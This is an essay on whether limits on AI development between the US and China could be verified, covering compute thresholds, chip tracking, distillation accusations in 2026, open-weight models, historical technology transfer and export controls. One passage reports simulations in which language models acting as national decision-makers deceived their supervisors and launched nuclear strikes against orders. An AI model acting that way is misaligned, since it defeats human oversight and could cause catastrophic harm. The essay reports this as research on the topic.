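Better algorithms would weaken the limit even if nobody cheated. Suppose the computing needed to get the same results halved each year, though progress could well be faster. After three years, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take 1.25 × 10^25, or about 4,000 chips running for 90 days or about 1,000 running for a year. The run would be well under the threshold, so nobody would have to declare it.

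The two governments could keep lowering the threshold, but then inspectors would have to watch many more sites, including ones with no part in frontier development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists progress in algorithms among the core difficulties. It also warns that governments may eventually have to monitor further training after a model's main run, and the computing the model uses to answer questions. A developer could stay just below 10^26 in the main run and add abilities afterwards.

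Even perfect verification that a developer stayed below a threshold would not prove that its model was safe. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that whether the threshold prevents the harm that worries governments is a separate question. For example, a smaller model trained on data about dangerous viruses might be legal and still be more dangerous than a larger one.

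### Finding the chips

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a country's declared computing is what the country says it is, and that there is no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. After interviewing 18 experts, they proposed six largely independent layers of verification. They think a full version of any one layer could be enough by itself, and that several together would cover each other's weaknesses.

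Whichever layers governments chose, they would need to know where the chips were. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow. A search would have to cover many buildings, and developers are getting better at linking distant sites for a single training run. To track the chips, inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Governments could start immediately if they were willing to let the inspectors in.

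The first count of China's chips would probably be the hardest. Even records kept in good faith may omit smuggled chips, and inspectors would need to monitor Chinese factories to count chips made in China, since sales records wouldn't cover them. If inspectors missed 8,000 chips at the start, China would have enough for the year-long run, however carefully inspectors watched the rest.

Inspectors might eventually be able to locate chips without entering the buildings that house them. A chip would respond to signals from servers in known places, and its response time would show roughly how far it was from each server. Inspectors might learn only the chip's general area. But each chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart expected that chips would need better protection against tampering before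 governments could rely on this method.

### Checking what the chips did

By counting a country's chips, inspectors can learn how much computing it could do, but not what it is using the chips for. A data center training a secret model looks the same on camera as one answering users' questions.

Each chip could log traces of its activity for confidential analysis, and inspectors would compare the logs with what the operator had declared. Baker and colleagues expect that this layer of verification could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error, which matters because a violation might occupy less than 1 per cent of a country's chips. Some of the technology already exists. Many chips check that their basic software is genuine when they start up, and some Nvidia chips can run approved programs in a sealed environment that hides the data from outsiders. As of 2025, nobody had shown that these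 features could withstand a determined government with physical access to the chips, and insecure chips might have to be replaced.

The second layer would use network taps to intercept the data chips send to each other. During training, large numbers of chips constantly exchange updates to the same model, so the traffic should reveal whether they are doing the work their owner has declared. Engineers could add some taps to existing data centres, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware. Researchers also still have to develop reliable ways to analyse the traffic.

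Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler way to use the same fact. Inspectors could require operators to divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. A group could still send text to users, but it couldn't exchange training updates with other groups quickly enough to be useful. At the speed assumed above, a single group would take about 62 years to perform 10^26 operations. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code. The method would become less reliable if developers learned to train models with much less communication between chips.

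The third layer relies on measurements such as electricity use. An operator would declare what its chips had been doing, and inspectors would repeat samples of the work on separate computers to see whether the results matched. Power meters would help show whether the declared work accounted for everything the chips had done. The meters are ordinary equipment, but predicting how much power a particular job should use and spotting data and code designed to fool the test are still research problems. Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order" for both governments to trust the computers that repeat the work, which would hold some of their most valuable secrets.

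They were more hopeful about a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip, monitor its work and perhaps destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The estimate covers only the engineering, and Washington and Beijing would still have to agree on a design and allow millions of the devices into their data centres.

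### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

The last three of Baker and colleagues' layers depend on people. A large training run needs engineers, managers and technicians, any of whom might reveal a violation. Governments could reward and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors could interview staff and check their accounts for inconsistencies. Both methods have precedents and need no new technology, so they could begin sooner than most of the others.

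It is less clear how well whistleblowing would work. A small, loyal team might keep a secret for a year, and a Chinese engineer who exposed a state project would take an enormous risk. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, but Beijing would have to let foreigners run such a program on its territory or find some other way to make it credible. An American violation would probably be more likely to leak than a Chinese one, so the United States might see whistleblowing as a less even bargain than counting chips.

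Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other country's permission, using informants, intercepted messages and hacking. Satellite pictures can reveal new buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing. Intelligence is also hard to use as proof, because a government that discovered a violation through a spy might have to expose the spy to convince anyone else, and Beijing could dismiss the accusation as it has dismissed accusations of hacking.

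### Whether verification is impossible

Dodge and Hochberg write that "proprietary technological models make effective verification impossible". In the part of their article that an AI model largely drafted, they add that nobody can inspect or cap computing time, trained models or engineering talent.

Dodge and Hochberg have a good case that limits on models and talent are hard to verify. Anyone can copy a model onto a few drives, and nobody can limit what engineers know. Limits on computing time are easier to verify because it requires chips, which are physical objects that need power and cooling. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want Washington to restrict physical chips, access through cloud services and even "the chips already in the wild". It could hardly do so without finding out where many of those chips are.

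Their two positions can be reconciled because verification has to meet a much higher standard than export controls do. Export controls aim to slow China down, so every chip they stop helps, even if others get through. But an inspection system that missed 3 per cent of a country's chips might miss the entire violation. Dodge and Hochberg are right that current controls fall well short of the standard for verification.

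The people who designed the verification proposals don't claim the tools are ready. Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to deal with every obstacle they identified, but expected cheats could get around the hardware layers until researchers had made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, because inspectors with enough access could often make up for missing technology. They assumed strong political will and some cooperation from the countries under inspection, and McGuire argues that China would supply neither.

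Most of these detailed designs appeared after 2022, so officials who thought that year that they couldn't verify a limit on AI had good reason. They would still be right about a limit that had to take effect next month without inspectors. The claim that no future system could work has much less support, because nobody has shown that the technical problems are insoluble. But governments have not yet tested the designs against serious attempts to cheat.

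### Measuring a model's behaviour

A limit on what models can do, or how they behave, would be harder to verify than a limit on computing. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare the problem with nuclear inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked alike from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. AI researchers have no comparable instrument to detect whether a model will do something dangerous. They can test it and study its internal workings, but experts don't agree on how much the results prove.

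A government might not even know whether it was complying with limits on AI. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which language models acting as national decision-makers escalated conflicts, deceived their supervisors and sometimes launched nuclear strikes against orders. They argue that no arms control agreement would be realistically enforceable if countries relied on such models for military decisions. Simulations are weak evidence of what armed forces would permit, but the verification problem doesn't depend on them, because a country can't prove to its rival that a system will behave as intended if its own engineers aren't sure.

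Fujimoto and Benz see a closer parallel in the ban on biological weapons, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. Private laboratories all over the world do biological research, and much of it could serve either medicine or war. They expect military AI to be even harder to check, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

They still think limits on computing might work if applied only to military AI, leaving civilian innovation alone. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to danger in military systems than in general ones, and want researchers to test this. Companies might accept the narrower limit more easily, but inspectors would again have to tell military from civilian work. A government could train a model in a commercial data centre, call it a business product and hand it to the army later.

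### Solutions that create new problems

That is one of several cases in which solving one verification problem makes another worse. Fujimoto and Benz mention a common criticism of arms control, that greater transparency may reveal a state's weaknesses and let an adversary exploit them. The proposals for AI raise more specific versions of this problem.

A network tap that can recognise a secret training run has to examine data passing between the chips, which would also make it useful for spying. After the Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks, few American companies would welcome a device that Beijing had helped to design. China would have the same worry about an American one. The designers could make the tap report less, perhaps only a yes or no, but then each government would have to trust a device whose evidence it couldn't examine.

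Recording activity on the chip avoids the need for a separate tap, but it requires trusting the chipmaker. Beijing might suspect an American chip of sending secrets to the United States, while Washington might suspect that a Chinese chip was leaving some of its work out of the log. Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop a way to scan a finished chip and check that it matches its published design, which they still listed as an unsolved problem in 2025.

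A verification device could also enforce the rules by shutting down chips that break them. That would solve slow punishment, but it would give whoever controlled the shutdowns enormous power over a rival's economy. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, but if the suspected cheat were one of them, it could block its own punishment.

Concentrating a country's chips in a few large data centres would make them easier to count, but also easier to attack. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, the strategist Karl Mueller considers how a country might protect its AI industry from attack by a rival that feared falling behind. Hiding important sites and spreading the work among many of them would help. An inspection agreement would require the opposite, and the inspectors' list of locations would be useful to anyone planning an attack. Mueller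 notes that a country can't maximise both its safety and the vulnerability that would reassure its rivals.

These conflicts affect some agreements more than others. A rule that covered only the largest data centres could begin with chip counts and cameras, which reveal much less than a tap on the network. These lighter checks would make cheating easier, so they would suit a limit that a rival could break without gaining a decisive advantage. A ban on all further frontier development would need far more intrusive checks.

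The United States could learn much about these methods before negotiating with anyone. Many of the same tools could verify domestic rules, and Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects in which experts try to defeat them. For example, an American company could try to hide a training run in its own data centre while American inspectors looked for it. The test would expose no American secrets to China, and if the inspectors failed, US officials would know not to rely on the method there.

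## How sharing technology could close the US lead

McGuire feared that joint management would mean deliberately giving China the American companies' secrets that inspectors might learn by accident, and that China would use them to win. He didn't say which technology he had in mind, and AI knowledge can reach a rival in at least five ways. Scientists from both countries can do research together. Companies can publish their methods, share techniques for making models safe, or publish a model's weights (its trained parameters). A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by asking it questions and training on the answers.

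None of these supplies compute. A Chinese company that knew every American method would still need chips to train its next model and run it for customers. McGuire estimated in 2026 that China would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American companies that year. However, Chinese firms can also buy, smuggle or rent foreign chips.

### A simple model of a shared lead

Suppose that China would trail the United States by g months if it worked alone, and that every American advance reaches it after d months. China can rely on whichever gets it there sooner, so:

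gap = the smaller of g and d

McGuire's essay puts the US lead over China at eight months. If every American advance reached China after three months, the lead would shrink to at most three months, however fast American developers moved. China would have January's best American model in April, even if that model was ten times better than the previous one.

Faster progress would make a three-month lead more useful, but it would also increase the advantage the leader gives up by sharing. McGuire writes that AI models, which he calls the most powerful hacking weapons ever created, are doubling in capability every four months. At that rate, a model eight months ahead of its rival is four times as capable, and a model three months ahead is about 1.7 times as capable. If capability doubled every two months, a model eight months ahead would be 16 times as capable, and a model three months ahead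 about 2.8 times.

The model assumes that China receives every advance, including the benefit of American compute. China would get that benefit from a finished AI model, because the computing needed to train it has already been done, but not from a published method. Researchers sometimes multiply a developer's computing power by the efficiency of its methods to get its "effective compute". In an invented example where the leader's effective compute grows tenfold each year, a follower eight months behind has a little more than a fifth as much. If the follower has a third of the leader's chips, the shortage of chips accounts for 5.7 months of the gap and weaker methods for the other 2.3. Sharing all the leader's methods immediately would therefore cut the gap only to 5.7 months, while sharing finished models after a three-month delay would cut it to three.

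Copying alone can't put China ahead, so McGuire's prediction of "losing in the end" depends on China having some other advantage. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, he suggested that China might put AI to use faster than the United States, and that it has more people, data and energy. If American organisations took twelve months to put a new model to work and Chinese ones took eight, an eight-month lead in models would let the Americans start using each new one four months before the Chinese started using its equivalent. If that lead shrank to three months, the Chinese would start one month before the Americans.

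That is the most plausible way sharing technology could give China the lead, but it depends on China deploying AI faster than the US, and McGuire himself wasn't sure how large that advantage would be. He thought faster deployment couldn't make up for a US lead of 18 to 24 months.

### Joint research and published methods

American and Chinese scientists collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, even though their governments have cooperated very little on AI, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Companies have also worked in both countries. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks than before. The team published its method, so American developers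 could use it as soon as Chinese ones could.

The laboratory also developed people, including its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, who later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. People who work together share knowledge that papers usually leave out, such as how to tell early that a training run is going wrong or which promising ideas have already failed. A joint project to build frontier models would expose Chinese engineers to much of this knowledge, along with methods that American companies keep secret. McGuire's fear is most justified here, because the engineers would keep what they had learned even if the project collapsed.

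Publishing methods gives away less than sharing finished models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if every developer had the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in computing power and data. He noted that the originator of a published idea would still keep a brief advantage, because rivals need time and skill to put it into practice. The United States has far more computing power than China, so sharing methods would be less dangerous for it.

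But Bostrom also gave a safety reason to worry about openness. Suppose a developer has built a very powerful system and needs another six months to make it controllable. With an eight-month lead it could do the work and still be first, but with a three-month lead it would fall behind halfway through and be tempted to skip the work. He made a similar point about safety measures that make a system slower or less capable, since a leader can adopt them and stay ahead only if its rivals are some way behind.

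This is a good argument for a lead, provided the leader would use it to be careful. A government that wanted the largest possible lead might never decide it was far enough ahead to stop. An agreement by both countries to pause for six months would also make time for the work, if each could check that the other had stopped.

American companies have become much more secretive since Bostrom wrote. In 2017 the leading laboratories regularly presented their latest work at conferences, but OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and training details. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have often explained more about how they built their models, so American developers can learn from them too. The exchange would still be unequal if both sides shared everything, because the side that is ahead has more to teach.

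### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A developer that might once have paid physicists to write thousands of problems with worked solutions can now generate them with a model that is already good at physics. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

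DeepSeek measured how well this works in January 2025. It trained a model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's much larger R1. The smaller model then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems on a difficult mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead trained the original model to reason by trial and error, it solved only 47 per cent, even though that method used far more computing. DeepSeek added that going beyond the best existing models might still require stronger base models and larger-scale training.

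Distillation can save a follower a great deal of time and compute, but it works only on abilities that someone else has already developed. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that it can speed up some parts of training but not all of them, and that it can't replace the chips needed to run a model for users. He also pointed out that distillation becomes more useful as American models improve. Even if the United States used AI to speed up its own AI research, China would still gain part of each improvement through distillation.

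The delay usually begins when a company releases a model, because outsiders can't query a model they can't access. A company can lengthen the delay by withholding its best model, but then it gives up the revenue from that model.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made similar accusations that month. The campaigns used infrastructure designed to evade detection, according to Just Security.

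The White House made the same accusation in April, a few weeks before Trump went to Beijing. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned in a memo that such copying lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. To discredit China's free models, he also wrote that there was "nothing open about supposedly open models" built this way, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. The administration planned to warn American companies, help them coordinate their defences and look for ways to punish those responsible. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that these plans would frighten Chinese laboratories.

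On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a more detailed joint advisory. It named the three companies that Anthropic had accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory listed the models each company had targeted and explained how each had disguised its requests. The targets included Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

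The agencies said the companies had broken the American companies' terms of use by sending requests through several routes to get around access restrictions. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, describes one of the cheaper methods, buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded by telling the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. The Commerce Ministry focused less on denying that distillation had taken place. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and that Washington was applying a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry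 promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The Chinese embassy had already called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

The Commerce Ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the American advisory also calls it legitimate and useful. But the ministry doesn't explain the alleged use of thousands of fake accounts, which a company wouldn't need to distil its own model.

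The evidence that Chinese companies copied American models is fairly strong. Several American developers reported it independently, and three agencies backed them with specific claims about methods and targets. But the developers compete with the companies they accuse and would benefit from restrictions on them, and outsiders can't examine the full account records. The evidence of government involvement is weaker. The agencies said the activity took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered it. CyberScoop reports that the agencies also inferred from the scale of the activity that distillation was a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI, but companies might copy on a large scale just to save money.

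Nobody has publicly established how many months of progress the copying gave China. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the text used to train DeepSeek's V3 model in 2024, but the number of tokens is a poor guide because well-chosen answers can teach a model far more than the same amount of ordinary text. McGuire's eight-month figure already includes whatever China gained from copying, so the gap might be larger without it.

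All this copying took place without an agreement to share anything, and refusing joint management did not prevent it. An agreement that kept American models under American control would not necessarily make copying easier. It might even ban copying, though the ban would be as hard to enforce as the 2015 promise on commercial hacking.

### Open-weight models change direction

A company that publishes its model's weights gives away a finished product and can't take it back. Whoever downloads the weights doesn't necessarily get the data, code or experience needed to build the next version, but avoids the whole cost of training the current one.

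For a time, open models mostly carried technology out of the United States. Meta's Llama models were among the best open models in 2023 and 2024, and Chinese developers built on them. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted an early Llama model to gather and process military intelligence. The model was fairly small and already out of date, so the case shows that the military was interested in American open models, but not that it gained much from this one.

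By 2026 the best open models were Chinese. Chan reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was gaining users in the United States, where some users found Chinese models cheaper and more efficient than American ones. In November The Record described a report in which the Republican chairs of two House committees said that American companies of all sizes were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs considered this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

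American companies now download free AI models from China, the country McGuire feared would take American technology. Chinese developers benefit from giving their models away because doing so attracts users and outside programmers, and makes it harder for American competitors to charge high prices. This doesn't refute McGuire, because the strongest American models are still ahead and still closed, and an American laboratory gains little from downloading a weaker model. If the accusations about distillation are right, some of the ability in the Chinese models also came from American ones.

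China's releases also limit how far everyone else can fall behind. If its best open model is eight months behind the American frontier when it is released, any country or company with the chips to run it is then only eight months behind too. The United States could not change that even if it stopped publishing weights, but China could, because its companies choose when to release their models.

### How other technologies reached China

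McGuire said the United States would lose AI "like we have with so many other technologies", but gave no examples. The best-known cases involve theft, competition, or the transfer of technology as a condition of doing business, and only such transfers resemble an agreement to share.

The theft from American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company, is one of the clearest cases. The company made the electronics and software that controlled wind turbines built by its largest customer, the Chinese company Sinovel. In 2011 Sinovel stopped accepting deliveries while owing American Superconductor more than $100 million. Sinovel had secretly recruited an engineer at American Superconductor's Austrian subsidiary, who copied the source code so that Sinovel could run its turbines without paying. American Superconductor lost more than $1 billion in market value and cut almost 700 jobs, over half its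 workforce. An American jury convicted Sinovel in 2018, and it had to pay $59 million.

American Superconductor lost a great deal when Sinovel stole its code, but the theft didn't secure Sinovel's future. Sinovel was China's largest turbine maker in 2010, then suffered years of losses, and the Shanghai stock exchange delisted it in 2020. Other Chinese manufacturers took over the market.

Nortel, the Canadian telecommunications company, is a less certain case. Hackers who appeared to be working from China had access to its network from at least 2000, using passwords taken from seven executives, including the chief executive. Brian Shields, who led Nortel's internal investigation, found they had downloaded research reports, business plans and emails. Nortel filed for bankruptcy in 2009, and Shields believes the hacking contributed. But Nortel had also expanded recklessly during the internet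 boom, lost most of its value in the crash and had to correct years of false accounts. Although there is good evidence of a long intrusion, nobody has shown who received the documents or how they used them, so there is only weak evidence that the hacking destroyed the company.

High-speed rail is the better comparison for joint development. In 2004 China's railway ministry invited foreign companies to supply fast trains on condition that they transfer technology to Chinese partners. A group led by Kawasaki of Japan won an order for 60 trains. It delivered three complete and six in parts, and its Chinese partner built the other 51. By 2010 the partner was producing a faster model that China called its own, while Kawasaki complained that the trains were largely copies of its technology. China's state-owned train maker is now the largest in the world.

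If Kawasaki had refused, a competitor would probably have taken the order. That gave China leverage it lacks in AI, where American companies lead without needing Chinese partners and Washington can forbid them to share their technology. Still, McGuire could fairly say that the arrangement began as cooperation and ended with the foreign partner facing a much larger rival.

China's rise in solar panels was closer to ordinary competition. The American laboratory Bell Labs made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Half a century later, Chinese companies bought production lines from Western equipment makers, built huge factories with heavy state support and cut prices until most foreign manufacturers left the business. China now has more than 80 per cent of the world's capacity at every main stage of production. Chinese military hackers also stole from an American solar manufacturer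 in 2012, but Chinese companies already dominated the market by then.

The examples of trains and solar panels support a narrower claim than McGuire's, which is that Chinese manufacturers can often expand faster and sell more cheaply than anyone else once they have a technology and the equipment to make it. Sharing AI methods would not give them enough advanced chips or the best machines to make them, so they could not repeat what they did with solar panels unless China also overcame that shortage.

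### Reactors and locks

The United States has deliberately shared dangerous technology before. In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a plan to help other countries use nuclear energy for electricity, medicine and research. The United States then supplied dozens of countries with research reactors, fuel and training. At a 1955 conference in Geneva, American and other scientists described how to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, a process that had been secret.

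In 1956 Canada agreed to build a research reactor in India, and the United States supplied the heavy water needed to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. Many of India's nuclear scientists also trained in the United States. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor and called it a peaceful explosion. Leonard Weiss, who helped write American non-proliferation law as a Senate aide, is among the critics who argue that Atoms for Peace sped up the spread of nuclear weapons.

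Defenders of the programme can reply that much of the science would have spread anyway, because the Soviet Union, Britain and France were also ready to supply reactors. American help gave Washington some influence over how other countries used the technology, and the programme led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. Without the programme, more countries might have built reactors with no inspections.

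Atoms for Peace is a better warning about spreading AI to many countries than about losing a lead to China. The Soviet Union had already tested its own bomb in 1949, so it didn't need the programme to catch up. India took 14 years to test a nuclear device after the reactor started running, because it also had to separate the plutonium and design the device, whereas a country that received a finished AI model could use it the same day.

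By contrast, sharing permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons that McGuire cited as an example of quiet cooperation with Moscow, did not make Soviet bombs more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues recount that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both governments wanted to prevent an unauthorised explosion, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the warheads.

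In the early 1990s, China also asked for information on the locks. President Bill Clinton's administration refused because it thought answering would reveal too much about how American weapons were designed. By then the best locks were built deep into the warhead instead of being attached to it, so they had become much harder to explain without describing the weapon too.

Many AI safety techniques are more like the later locks. A rule about who may start a large training run can be separate from the model, but a technique that makes a model follow instructions is part of its training and may make it easier to use for war as well as for peaceful work.

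### Which safety knowledge rivals could share

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how hard it can be to separate safety research from work that makes AI more capable. People compare a model's answers, and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the technique to make AI do what people want, but it also made models far more useful and helped OpenAI turn its language models into ChatGPT. If American researchers had shared it with a rival purely for safety, they would also have handed over one of the decade's most valuable commercial techniques.

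Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers when rivals cooperate on AI safety research. Cooperation could advance AI everywhere, help the rival more than the leader, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They also examine four areas where governments or experts have proposed cooperation.

| Area | What rivals might work on | What could go wrong |
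|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to prove claims about models, chips or training runs | A rival studies sensitive hardware, or builds in a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Common definitions, safety procedures and reporting rules | Governments shape the standards to favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared research software, testing tools or computing clusters | A rival uses the tools or chips to build more capable models |
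| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do and how they behave | Ways of drawing out a model's best performance also improve it |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. A method for proving how much computing went into a training run need not help anyone train a better model. The two sides can also limit what a verification device reveals, as the Open Skies Treaty did by allowing observation flights to carry only certified cameras and other sensors of an agreed resolution. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, so that neither government could easily hide a flaw in them.

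The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The exercise, called the Joint Verification Experiment, helped the two governments agree on how to check compliance with a treaty limiting the size of underground tests. The scientists had to learn about each other's instruments and test sites, but they didn't have to explain how to build a bomb.

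Sharing a protocol transfers little capability when it contains only what both sides already know. This would be true of a definition of a serious AI incident and rules for reporting one, which the channel agreed in September 2026 still lacked. Negotiators might fight over the wording anyway, since each government would benefit from a definition that covered the other country's products but missed its own.

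Sharing evaluations requires more care. Testers often try to draw out a model's best performance to learn how dangerous it could be in skilled hands. One early method was to tell a model to think step by step, which greatly improved its answers on many tasks. Developers later built the same idea into reasoning models. A test of how well a model can help design a weapon can also be used by anyone trying to build such a model to measure their progress. Tests for false or biased statements reveal much less.

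Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing models before release may or may not help China build stronger models, depending on what American officials share. They could describe when companies test, who reviews the results and what happens after a failure without telling China how to make a model stronger. Sharing their best methods for drawing out a model's hidden abilities would be riskier. Sharing methods that researchers have already published would add little risk, since Chinese developers can read them too.

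These are judgements about kinds of research, and Bucknall and colleagues didn't measure how much capability any exchange would pass on or weigh that risk against the benefits. Their distinction between areas is still more useful than a general rule for or against sharing. Bostrom reached a compatible conclusion in 2017, arguing that openness about source code and science could make a dangerous race closer, but that openness about safety measures was plausibly good.

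Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could develop common standards for securing model weights without revealing their own defences or the weights themselves. Better security in China would benefit the United States by making it harder for criminals or terrorists to steal a powerful closed model, but it would also make it harder for American intelligence agencies to find out what that model could do. Washington faced less of a conflict over the early nuclear locks, because American satellites could still count Soviet missiles whether or not the warheads had locks.

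## Keeping a lead by denying China chips

Refusing to share AI methods does little good if a rival has enough chips to work out the methods itself. McGuire's case for competing with China therefore depends on whether the United States can withhold chips, for how long, and how far behind that leaves Chinese developers. By late 2026, there were four years of evidence on these questions.

### What the 2022 rules covered

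The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, announced the rules on 7 October 2022 and phased them in over two weeks. To justify them, the Bureau wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and track its own citizens, and that China intended to lead the world in AI by 2030.

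The rules restricted four stages of the supply chain where American companies were dominant, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*:

1. Companies needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips. The limit caught chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. A fast gaming chip that worked alone stayed legal, because officials were aiming at chips that train models by working together in large numbers.
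2. Factories abroad could not make such chips for Chinese designers, even designers who had pirated the American software they needed.
3. Chinese factories could not buy American machines for making advanced chips, and Americans needed a licence to help run those factories.
4. Chinese toolmakers could not buy American components to build advanced machines of their own.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) restricted sales to factories in China that made logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, and set separate thresholds for two kinds of memory. The number names a generation of chipmaking, and smaller means more advanced. Sellers could apply for a licence, but officials would start from a "presumption of denial", which in practice meant a ban. They would be more lenient if the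 factory belonged to a foreign company.

The rules applied to all of China because narrower ones had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres. CSIS found that one of those centres kept building leading supercomputers with the banned processors, which it bought through shell companies. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which gives the armed forces access to the best commercial technology, made it even harder to sell chips to Chinese companies without also supplying the military.

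The restrictions on machines also addressed an objection critics had raised in September 2022, when only the ban on Nvidia's and AMD's chips was public. Nvidia made about 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China, by one brokerage's estimate. Critics argued that if it had to leave, its customers would have to buy from Chinese designers, who would gain the revenue they needed to catch up. CSIS thought this reasoning sound but incomplete, because Chinese designers would still need somewhere to make their chips.

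### How an American rule reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Export law normally covers goods that leave a country. When a Chinese company sends a design to TSMC in Taiwan and TSMC ships the finished chips to China, nothing leaves the United States. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control such shipments by treating some foreign goods as American if their makers used American technology, software or equipment to produce them. Every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the rule can apply to any advanced chip.

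In 2020 the first Trump administration applied the rule to chips for Huawei, whoever made them. Huawei's chip design business, HiSilicon, lost its manufacturer and nearly disappeared from the market for several years. The 2022 version depends on what the chip can do and where it is going, so it applies even to Chinese companies that the US government has never accused of anything. A factory that ignored it would risk losing American machines, spare parts and the engineers who maintain the machines. TSMC could not make its best chips without them, so it has a strong reason to obey an American law in Taiwan.

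### Four years of changes

To keep selling in China, Nvidia soon cut the speed at which its best chips exchanged data from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower versions there as the A800 and H800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that officials had put too much weight on this speed, which manufacturers could easily understate or adjust. It argues that officials had also underestimated how far a developer could get by using a larger number of weaker chips.

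In October 2023 the Bureau switched to measures of a chip's total processing performance and its performance per unit of area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had less processing power but fast memory, so it was well suited to running trained models. The Biden administration left the H20 legal, which McGuire now calls an oversight.

In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, its Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the Diffusion Rule. It was meant to stop China from getting computing power through other countries. Eighteen close partners would have been able to buy chips freely, most other countries would have faced a limit on their total purchases, and China and Russia would have remained under a near-ban. The rule would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed American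 models. Many governments resented being placed in the middle group, and some American companies lobbied against the rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule.

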